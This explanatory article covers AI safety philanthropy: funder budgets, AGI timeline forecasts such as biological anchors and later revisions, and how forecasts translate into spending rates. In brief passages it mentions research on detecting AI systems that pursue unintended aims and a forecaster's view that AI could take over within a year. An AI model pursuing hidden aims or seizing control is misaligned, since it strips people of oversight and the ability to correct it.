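# AGI timeline forecasts and how fast AI safety funders spend their money

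## Who funds AI safety and why the arrival date matters to them

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or loss of control. Few philanthropists funded this work a decade ago, but in 2026 they expect to give more than $1.5 billion. How fast they should give depends partly on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which nobody knows. Most writers use the term for AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Some funders prefer to forecast transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Definitions vary among forecasters, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different events.

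If AGI arrives soon, money that a foundation keeps invested may come too late to help. If it is far off, a foundation that spends everything now will have nothing left for the years that matter most. This raises the question of whether forecasts of the arrival date change how fast funders spend, and whether the spending can change the forecasts, since funders pay some of the forecasters.

### What the money buys

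The field's largest donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described three uses for their AI safety money. Some pays to find out what the most advanced systems can do, for instance by testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or dangerous biological research. Some pays for safeguards, including policy think tanks and research on detecting AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The rest pays to train people to work on these problems in government, universities and nonprofits.

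The grants vary widely in size. In 2019 the couple's grant advisers made a first grant of $250,000 to a summer program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. The program began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving's post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organization under Geoffrey Irving, as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. The same post urges grantees to consider higher salaries and bigger budgets for computing power, two costs that rise when a nonprofit competes with AI companies for the same researchers.

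Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that AI safety needs charitable funding even though AI companies have plenty of money. In its view, a company collects the rewards of a more capable system at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Competition then pushes each company to spend too little on safety. Companies do employ safety researchers, and pay some of them millions of dollars a year, so the argument applies only to the safety work that companies leave undone.

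### Who gives it

The figures below come from the November 1 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Adviser and funder, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
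| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit grantmaker | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | not listed | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
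| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, begun in 2026 | $0 | $45M |

Some of the 2026 figures may overstate spending on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is too low, because Manifund built it from a public grants database that omits some grants.

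Even so, funding is highly concentrated. Across every funder on the list, including several smaller ones not shown here, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of what funders expect to give in 2026. The couple's share is larger still, because Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, nearly half of it, and put a tentative $5 million or so into the first round of Lightcone Commons. When Coefficient Giving and the couple change their minds about timing, the whole field's budget therefore changes too.

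### The donors and their adviser

Tuna and Moskovitz give through Good Ventures, a foundation they started in 2011. It has no staff of its own. Instead, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to set up a separate project that became Open Philanthropy. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures. Its employees choose causes, look for organizations worth funding, investigate them and recommend grants. The money may then come from a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities), the Good Ventures Foundation or one of Coefficient Giving's own nonprofit arms, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. When people say that Open Philanthropy "gave" a grant, they usually mean that it recommended the grant and Good Ventures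 paid.

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are separate but not fully independent, since Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. They stayed separate so that Coefficient Giving could serve other donors too, and it increasingly does. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of the $1 billion or more it directed across all causes in 2025.

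This arrangement splits the decision about when to spend. The adviser judges what an extra dollar would achieve this year compared with a later one. The donors, who intend to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes, decide how quickly to do so. In March 2025, Alexander Berger, the adviser's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that, with timelines apparently getting shorter, a central and open question was whether to advise Good Ventures to "spend significantly faster" (Berger, 2025). He said one major factor, though by no means the only one, was whether the staff could find enough good opportunities to spend the money on quickly.

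### From a date to a yearly budget

In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AGI or transformative AI arrives. People often give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The median leaves out information a funder would want. For example, two forecasters can share a median of 2040 while one gives a 20% chance of arrival within the next three years and the other gives 2%.

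A funder's spending rate is the share of its capital that it spends in a year. A funder that spends down gives away all its capital by some date, while a traditional endowment is meant to last forever.

Take a fund of $1 billion that wants to give the same amount every year and run out just as AGI arrives. If the money earns nothing, a five-year horizon means $200 million a year and a 30-year horizon means $33 million. Now suppose that the money earns 5% a year after inflation, and that the fund makes its grants at the end of each year. For a horizon of *n* years, the yearly sum is

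$1 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05^(−*n*))

which comes to about $231 million for five years and $65 million for 30. Measured against the starting capital, those are spending rates of 23% and 6.5%. Both rates climb later, because the grants stay level while the pot shrinks. The slower fund gives away far more in total, $1.95 billion against $1.15 billion, provided that it gets its 30 years.

If the fund plans for 30 years and AGI arrives at the end of year five, it has given $325 million and still holds about $917 million, which can no longer pay for preparation. If it plans for five years and AGI takes 30, it has nothing left to give for the last 25 years. Which mistake is worse depends on things the example leaves out, such as how much a fifth year of $231 million in grants achieves when the best organizations already have money, and whether other donors step in once the fund is empty. The example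 also treats every grant made after AGI as worthless, which is too harsh. If later grants kept some of their value, waiting too long would be less harmful.

Patient giving means investing now to give more later. At 5% a year, a dollar becomes $1.63 in ten years and $4.32 in 30. Urgent giving means spending most of the money soon, on the view that later money will do less good. A short timeline is the obvious reason for urgency, but funders with longer timelines may also give early because the benefits of a grant can grow. The $250,000 that went to MATS in 2019 helped start a program that has since trained hundreds of researchers, a return few investments would have matched. However, a single success picked out afterward is weak evidence about the average early grant.

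Funders who delay spending can benefit from what people learn in the meantime, which is a better argument for waiting than compound interest. In March 2025 Berger expected technical safety research to become more productive over the next few years, because AI systems were becoming capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behavior directly. On that view, some research is best done fairly close to the arrival of transformative AI, when researchers have realistic systems to experiment on. A funder who expects transformative AI in ten years might therefore save money for years six to nine without doubting that forecast.

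### What else sets the pace

The arrival date is one of several factors in how fast funders give, and the others can be enough to speed up giving by themselves. Global health is the clearest case. In November 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to programs that GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria, which brought their commitments for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives reasons that have nothing to do with when AGI arrives. Tuna and Moskovitz had long wanted to spend faster. They and their adviser expected much more money for such programs in the coming years, so they wanted to fund good opportunities before the field got crowded. Grantees also needed time to grow.

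A funder's AI budget alone is not a reliable guide to its timelines. The same donors began spending faster at about the same time in a field with no AGI deadline, and some of the reasons overlap. In explaining the rapid growth of its AI safety giving, Coefficient Giving listed shorter timelines first and a possible wave of new donors second, but it did not say how much of the increase each accounted for.

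When a funder should spend depends partly on other donors. Grants tend to do the most good when a field's total funding stays steady from year to year, because a sudden spike pushes money into weaker projects. A funder with cash today should therefore spend before funders whose wealth is still tied up can give, as Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues. Much of the expected wealth is in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. This money isn't available to spend yet, and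 how much reaches any one cause depends on volatile share prices, how much the owners give away soon and what they choose to fund. It also depends partly on AI timelines, because fast AI progress is part of what makes the shares valuable.

Investment returns give funders a reason to wait, but a weaker one the shorter their horizon. In the $1 billion example, raising the return from zero to 5% nearly doubles the yearly budget of the 30-year fund but adds only about 15% to that of the five-year fund. A donor confident of a short timeline can therefore almost ignore how to invest.

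A shortage of staff can outweigh every other influence on how fast a funder spends. Grantmakers have to investigate each proposal and often have to recruit a founder for an organization that doesn't exist yet. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that without that hire the money would usually stay in an account for another year. A funder that is short of staff can believe AGI is close and still spend slowly, so its spending rate reflects its hiring more than its forecast.

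### When funders pay for forecasts

Funding could also influence the forecasts. Coefficient Giving has for years funded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress. In March 2026, Berger cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities, along with measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, to explain why continued fast progress had come to look like the default. Six months later, Coefficient Giving announced a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four years.

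This probably has an innocent explanation, at least in part. A funder that wants to know how fast AI is moving has to pay somebody to measure it, and a model's test score does not depend on who funded the test. Forecasts involve more judgment. A funder might prefer applicants who share its view of the future, or grantees might lean toward the view they think it holds. In either case, their agreement with the funder would look like independent confirmation when it partly reflected the funder's own opinion. But people who read the same evidence competently will also tend to agree. Knowing what the forecasters believed before they took the money would help separate these explanations.

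## The forecasts that funders produced: biological anchors and its successors

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was reasonable to expect a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He took the figure from conversations with technical advisers, and it helped justify the attention that senior staff gave to AI risk. By early 2019 the timelines question mattered more, because Open Philanthropy was planning a large expansion of its giving and had to choose which causes would get most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, described the choice in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The organization wanted to rely less on its advisers, and timelines seemed the most urgent factual question that could change how it divided its budget. People still dispute how far its answer determined its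 grants, and how to interpret the essay prizes that it later offered for arguments that might change its views.

Cotra expected to do a fairly simple check of the advisers' arguments, but it grew into a four-part draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She said the report came out of discussions with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. She released it as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share its graphs widely.

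### What Cotra was trying to date

Cotra kept the usual comparison with the Industrial Revolution, as she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the draft. In her report, she quantifies it as a roughly tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. A system that took over a good deal of office work and raised growth to 5% would fall well short of this standard.

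Nobody can observe how close such a system is, so Cotra used a measurable proxy, the computation needed to train it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this choice assumes computation is the main bottleneck. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation on a computer. The forecast estimates how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that many.

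### Six guesses at the computation

The brain is the only known example of this kind of intelligence, so Cotra used biology to estimate the first part. Her simplest comparison is with a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, it performs about 10^24 in the billion seconds from birth to about age 32. That is only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft player. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of about a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more data than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already processed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

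The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation in all animal brains at any moment, about 10^25 FLOP per second, to get 10^41 FLOP. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumed the average ancestor had a brain like a nematode worm's.

She put most weight on three estimates in between, which assume a neural network on roughly the scale of a brain and ask how much training it needs:

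training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the computation the network performs per second of its own experience, and *P* is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. *H* is the horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of the network does the job better than another. Cotra's central values were 10^16 for *F* and 3 × 10^14 for *P*, and her worked examples used a scaling estimate that set *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8. These values give about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. If each example lasts one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's own median for this case, based on full probability distributions, is about 10^38.

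The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A network can learn to write grammatical English from feedback on one word at a time. Cotra thought that such short-horizon training could automate some customer service and routine programming, but she suspected that a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so training for it might require feedback over months or years.

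Her last anchor, the genome, assumes that a system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra tested it on a smaller problem, training an AI to learn a new video game as fast as a person. She estimated that this would have cost $200 million in 2020 with an ordinary network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. If the genome anchor were right, the training would have cost a little over $2 million. Several teams had tried to build systems that learn this way but hadn't matched human speed, and she counted this against the anchor.

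| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
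| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment and said that other people's intuitions might reasonably differ. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because it implied that a company could have built transformative AI for $30 million to $1 billion, and several companies had that much money but none had done it. For the same reason, she cut the probability of very low requirements across all the anchors, which moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28. For the 10% of cases beyond the evolution anchor, she assumed no transformative AI this century. David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to mixing rival anchors in this way, according to *Roodman's Thoughts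 on Biological Anchors*.

### From computation to a date

Three trends determine when a given amount of computation becomes affordable, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out what Cotra assumed about each:

- **Algorithms:** Better methods halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years.
- **Hardware:** The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
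- **Spending:** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The sum doubles about every two years until 2040, then slows until it grows only as fast as the largest national economy, at about 3% a year.

A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. Cotra's round figure for 2020 was 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If the price halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys four times as much in 2025, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, that is worth about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2020. From 2025 to 2040 this "effective" computation then grows each year by a factor of

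2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/3) ≈ 2.35

where the terms stand for spending, hardware and algorithms. It reaches about 5 × 10^32 in 2040. If spending grows by only 3% a year from then on, the yearly factor drops to about 1.7.

On these assumptions, the short-horizon requirement becomes affordable in the mid-2030s, the medium-horizon requirement (3 × 10^34 FLOP) in about 2048, and the long-horizon requirement in about 2063. Each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by 2.7 years before 2040 and by 4.3 years after it. So if Cotra was wrong by a factor of a thousand about how computers compare with brains, the date moves by only 8 to 13 years. An error in the yearly growth factor compounds every year and can move the date further.

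The weights explain why the overall median is near 2050. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon one have 35% of the probability, and adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% makes 50%. This is approximate, since the anchors' distributions are wide and overlap. In the full model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution of compute requirements that somebody could afford by then. Cotra's best guesses gave about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which is 1.9 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.6 a year afterward. Her personal median was 2050, and she put 15% on arrival by 2036, not far above the 10% that Karnofsky had taken from his advisers four years earlier.

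Cotra's model gave very different dates with other people's inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar put those numbers into Cotra's model, kept her anchors, and got a median of about 2090. But by 2023 companies had already spent more on a training run than the $35 million the superforecasters had expected the largest one to cost by the end of 2024.

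### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 post, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation a brain uses is a poor guide to the computation an AI needs, because engineers will not build minds the way evolution did, and brains may be inefficient. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this to flight, since nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. In his paraphrase of Yudkowsky, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, two years before the end of the world someone will publish another such estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

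In the simplified calculation, a new method that cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of a million would move the date from 2048 to about 2029. Cotra's model had no good way of estimating how likely such a discovery was.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions about how AI would develop that Cotra had never made. He gave a better reply in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, where he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out. He argued that if fairly crude methods would work given enough computation, then the date when that much computation becomes affordable is a rough latest date for AI, and any cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute that bound. This works as a defense of the report, but it gives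 up much of what a funder wants. A latest date is a good reason not to plan for a century of grantmaking, but it doesn't help a funder choose between a five-year plan and a 25-year one.

Yudkowsky has so far been right that Cotra's forecast was too late, but wrong about why. He thought AI would arrive before 2050 whether deep learning paid off quickly or somebody found a new approach first. In February 2026, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that deep learning had paid off quickly. Progress since 2020 had come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and no new paradigm had replaced them.

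### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that a less capable system would count as transformative, that short-horizon training might be enough to produce it, and that the field was moving surprisingly fast. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a lower bar for transformative AI rather than new evidence about the pace of AI. She listed possible regulation, the enormous investment required and the difficulty of turning AI capabilities into economic change as reasons for longer timelines.

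A funder may care more about the hazard rate, the chance that AI arrives in a particular year if it hasn't already, than about the median date. Cotra's 2022 numbers imply a hazard rate of about 4.4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6.3% from then until 2040, and 2.2% in the 2040s. The median of 2040 doesn't show that the rate is highest in the late 2030s.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled AI's contribution to its own development, which Cotra's biological anchors model leaves out until transformative AI arrives. In Davidson's model, systems that can do some human work speed up research on chips and algorithms, and their success attracts investment, so progress accelerates before AI can do everything. He posted a draft in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the final report came out that June.

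Davidson kept a training requirement in line with Cotra's, 10^36 FLOP, and asked how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of human tasks, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. He thought a system that could do all of them would need about 10,000 times the effective computation of one that could do 20%. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth his model started from, that would take ten years. With the feedback it takes about three, and AI well beyond human ability follows within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. In Alexander's account, the arrival date moved from 2053 to 2043. The three years may matter more to a funder, because a foundation that waits until AI can visibly do a fifth of the world's work would have only about that long left to make its grants.

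### What the models got wrong

By 2025 there was enough data to check the inputs. Alexander found that Cotra had predicted hardware prices and spending well, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centers. Her large error was on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it actually improved by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually.

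Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classification programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research suggested the opposite, that progress looks slow on an easy task, where people have already found most of the improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Her adjustment made things worse, but the main problem was the 16-month estimate itself, which amounts to an improvement of only about 70% a year.

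John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Effective computation had been growing about 12-fold a year, but the model assumed 2.5-fold. (Alexander compares 10.7-fold growth with an expected 3.6-fold.) Correcting the growth rates moved the model's forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. In the simplified calculation above, 12-fold growth from 2025 makes the medium-horizon requirement affordable in about 2032 instead of 2048, without changing the biological assumptions.

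Crox's other correction rests on weaker evidence. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he acknowledged that this figure was hard to ground in data. From it he inferred that full automation needed only 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson had assumed. Together, the two corrections gave a date of late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of other assumptions, he settled on an average of 2030.

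Epoch had already dropped the biological anchors in 2023. Its Direct Approach model uses scaling laws, the measured relationship between computation and performance, to estimate how much computation is needed, and extrapolates recent trends for everything else. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median as 2036. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes Cotra's result. The strange comparisons with worms and genomes had little effect on how late the date was, though they attracted much of the criticism.

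Cotra's model was also too confident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that it used fixed halving times for prices and algorithms, although these were among the inputs she knew least about. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast in early 2026. A funder who used it to decide how much to save for later would have given far too little weight to early dates.

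### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she now expects AI to beat the best human experts at any task they could do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She thought it might take another year or two before such systems could run the factories and robots needed to make more of themselves.

She also described a panel in New York whose moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten or so panelists raised their hands. Cotra, whose timelines were somewhat longer, did not. Eight of the panelists then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the tension between these answers, some switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

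The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now has much shorter timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Its estimates of the probability that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

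These forecasts had changed a lot in a few months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. In mid-August the group reported that its timelines had barely changed. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

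Their other methods mostly agree. For example, extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. But several of these methods draw on evidence from the same company over the same few months, so they are not independent checks. METR's range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The low end would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would have surprised the group far less. Lifland and colleagues said they had rushed the post out and might have made modeling errors, though they doubted that these would overturn the conclusion. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong.

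Other forecasters have shortened their timelines too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano, whose discussions with Open Philanthropy helped start Cotra's report, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives funders about a year from December 2026 before AI takes over AI research, while Cotra's gives them perhaps four to six years before AI surpasses human experts at remote work.

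## How Open Philanthropy turned a time horizon into a yearly budget

Even with a forecast of when AI will arrive, a funder needs a funding bar to decide whether to approve a $2 million request this month. The bar is the lowest value per dollar at which the funder will still make a grant. A lower bar means more grants now and less money later. Between 2015 and 2023, Open Philanthropy worked with two ways of setting the bar, and timelines affect each differently.

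### Value-based and budget-based bars

Cotra set out the theory in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. If each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before, the last dollar a funder gives away will do the least. A dollar saved today ends up being spent on that last grant, so a grant today is worth making if each dollar would do more good than the last one. Each year, the funder should pay for everything that meets this value-based bar and save the rest.

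To set a budget-based bar, the funder decides how much it can afford to spend in a year, ranks the available grants from best to worst, and funds them in that order until the budget runs out, so the last grant funded marks the bar.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, two years to spend it and no investment income. This year it can make $40 million of grants that do 10 units of good per million dollars, and another $40 million that do 6. Next year it expects $40 million of grants at 10 units and $40 million at 4. With a value-based bar, the fund spends $60 million this year and $40 million next year, and does 920 units of good. With an even budget of $50 million a year, it does 900. The even budget loses little because the two years offer similar grants, and would lose much more if they differed greatly. But the fund can use the value-based bar only if it can predict what next year's grants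 will be worth.

If AGI arrives before the second year and makes that year's grants worthless, the fund should make all $80 million of the first year's grants. Timelines affect a value-based bar by changing what later grants are worth, but they affect a budget-based bar only if the funder uses them to choose how many years the money has to last.

### Five percent a year

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) combined the two approaches. Open Philanthropy would recommend grants worth up to 5% of the available capital each year, as long as each grant looked clearly better than giving cash to some of the world's poorest people, as the charity GiveDirectly does.

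The 5% came from two rough comparisons, and AI timelines played no part in the reasoning. US private foundations have to pay out at least 5% a year, so giving less than that is slow by the standards of large foundations. Five percent was also about what Tuna and Moskovitz could expect to earn on their investments after inflation, so spending at that rate would keep their capital roughly constant. The staff were still learning how to find good grants, and they planned to raise the percentage once they could give more.

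The cash benchmark was an early attempt to value the last dollar. GiveWell thought a donor could give away very large sums through GiveDirectly at any point in the next couple of decades, so saved money would have at least that use. It estimated that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a GiveDirectly recipient as to an average American. A grant that mainly helped Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar.

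A year later, Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, kept the 5% budget but changed his mind about the last dollar. He now guessed that it would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, most of which GiveWell rated at three to seven times as cost-effective as cash. To show why, he imagined four independent developments, each with a 10% chance of revealing a way to spend the last dollar five times as well as those charities could. The chance that at least one of them happens is

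1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

A 34% chance of doing five times as well as the top charities is worth 1.7 times as much as giving to them, even if the money would otherwise achieve nothing. This result depends heavily on the four developments being independent. If they all happened together or not at all, the chance would be only 10%, and the expected value would be half that of the top charities.

One of the four was that a cause such as AI risk would turn out to have room for far more money. Karnofsky already thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but he had seen few AI grants worth making. He thought that in several years AI might look more clearly imminent, and there might be billions of dollars' worth of ways to reduce the risk. A fairly short AI forecast was therefore a reason to save money in 2016, because it made the last dollar look more valuable.

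The new estimate had little effect on what the donors gave. Karnofsky called it tentative and unstable, and said it was of very limited use for judging particular grants. If he had followed it strictly, giving to GiveWell's top charities could have changed by more than $100 million a year whenever he changed his mind, which would have made it hard for charities and other donors to plan. He recommended $50 million, about as much as at the end of 2015. The budget didn't limit grants either, because the staff expected to finish investigating well under 5% of the capital in 2016. They expected the total to be more than $100 million, up from less than $20 million the year before.

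### What the last longtermist dollar would buy

By 2021 Cotra was trying to estimate the value of the last dollar of Open Philanthropy's "longtermist" giving, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future, mainly by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. Her colleagues in global health could use GiveWell's charities as a standard, but she had nothing comparable. She looked for what she called a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a program that could take an enormous amount of money without becoming much less effective.

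AI was a poor candidate because so few people worked on its risks that it wasn't clear who could spend the money. Cotra chose biosecurity, where research is expensive and many scientists already work. The program she imagined would fund vaccines against whole families of viruses, faster detection of new diseases and quicker drug development. She assumed that people would eventually learn to stop a new pathogen within weeks. If the money brought that ability forward from 2041 to 2040, it would remove part of one year's risk of an existential catastrophe from disease.

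Cotra estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per "world saved". At that price, a $2 billion program would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. She considered the price quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output. She meant the estimate to be conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. Her next project was a similar estimate for AI, with the money divided among about ten programs.

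None of this changed how fast Open Philanthropy spent. It was finding far fewer longtermist grants than it wanted, and a shortage of suitable grantees limited its spending more than its funding bar did. The project's main purpose was to find out whether longtermist giving could use all the money well if it ever received it.

Cotra thought AI spending should peak roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, whereas her colleagues' model for global health recommended giving away a constant fraction of the capital each year. Before that period, people would know too little about what was coming and there would be fewer of them to fund, and after it, other donors might already have given the field plenty of money. With her published median of 2050, the peak would come between 2040 and 2045, and with a median of 2032, it would come between 2022 and 2027. In an online question-and-answer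 session about a week after the interview came out, Cotra said the difference between those medians would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, but she did not say how it would affect the yearly budget.

### The pause of November 2022

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy was left with more good proposals to consider and less money to pay for them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and longtermist work lost a major funder. The leaders of FTX's Future Fund resigned in an open letter, saying they could no longer process grants, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. Meta's share price had also fallen, which reduced the money available from Moskovitz and Tuna. The number of people doing longtermist work was growing, and so was Open Philanthropy's spending.

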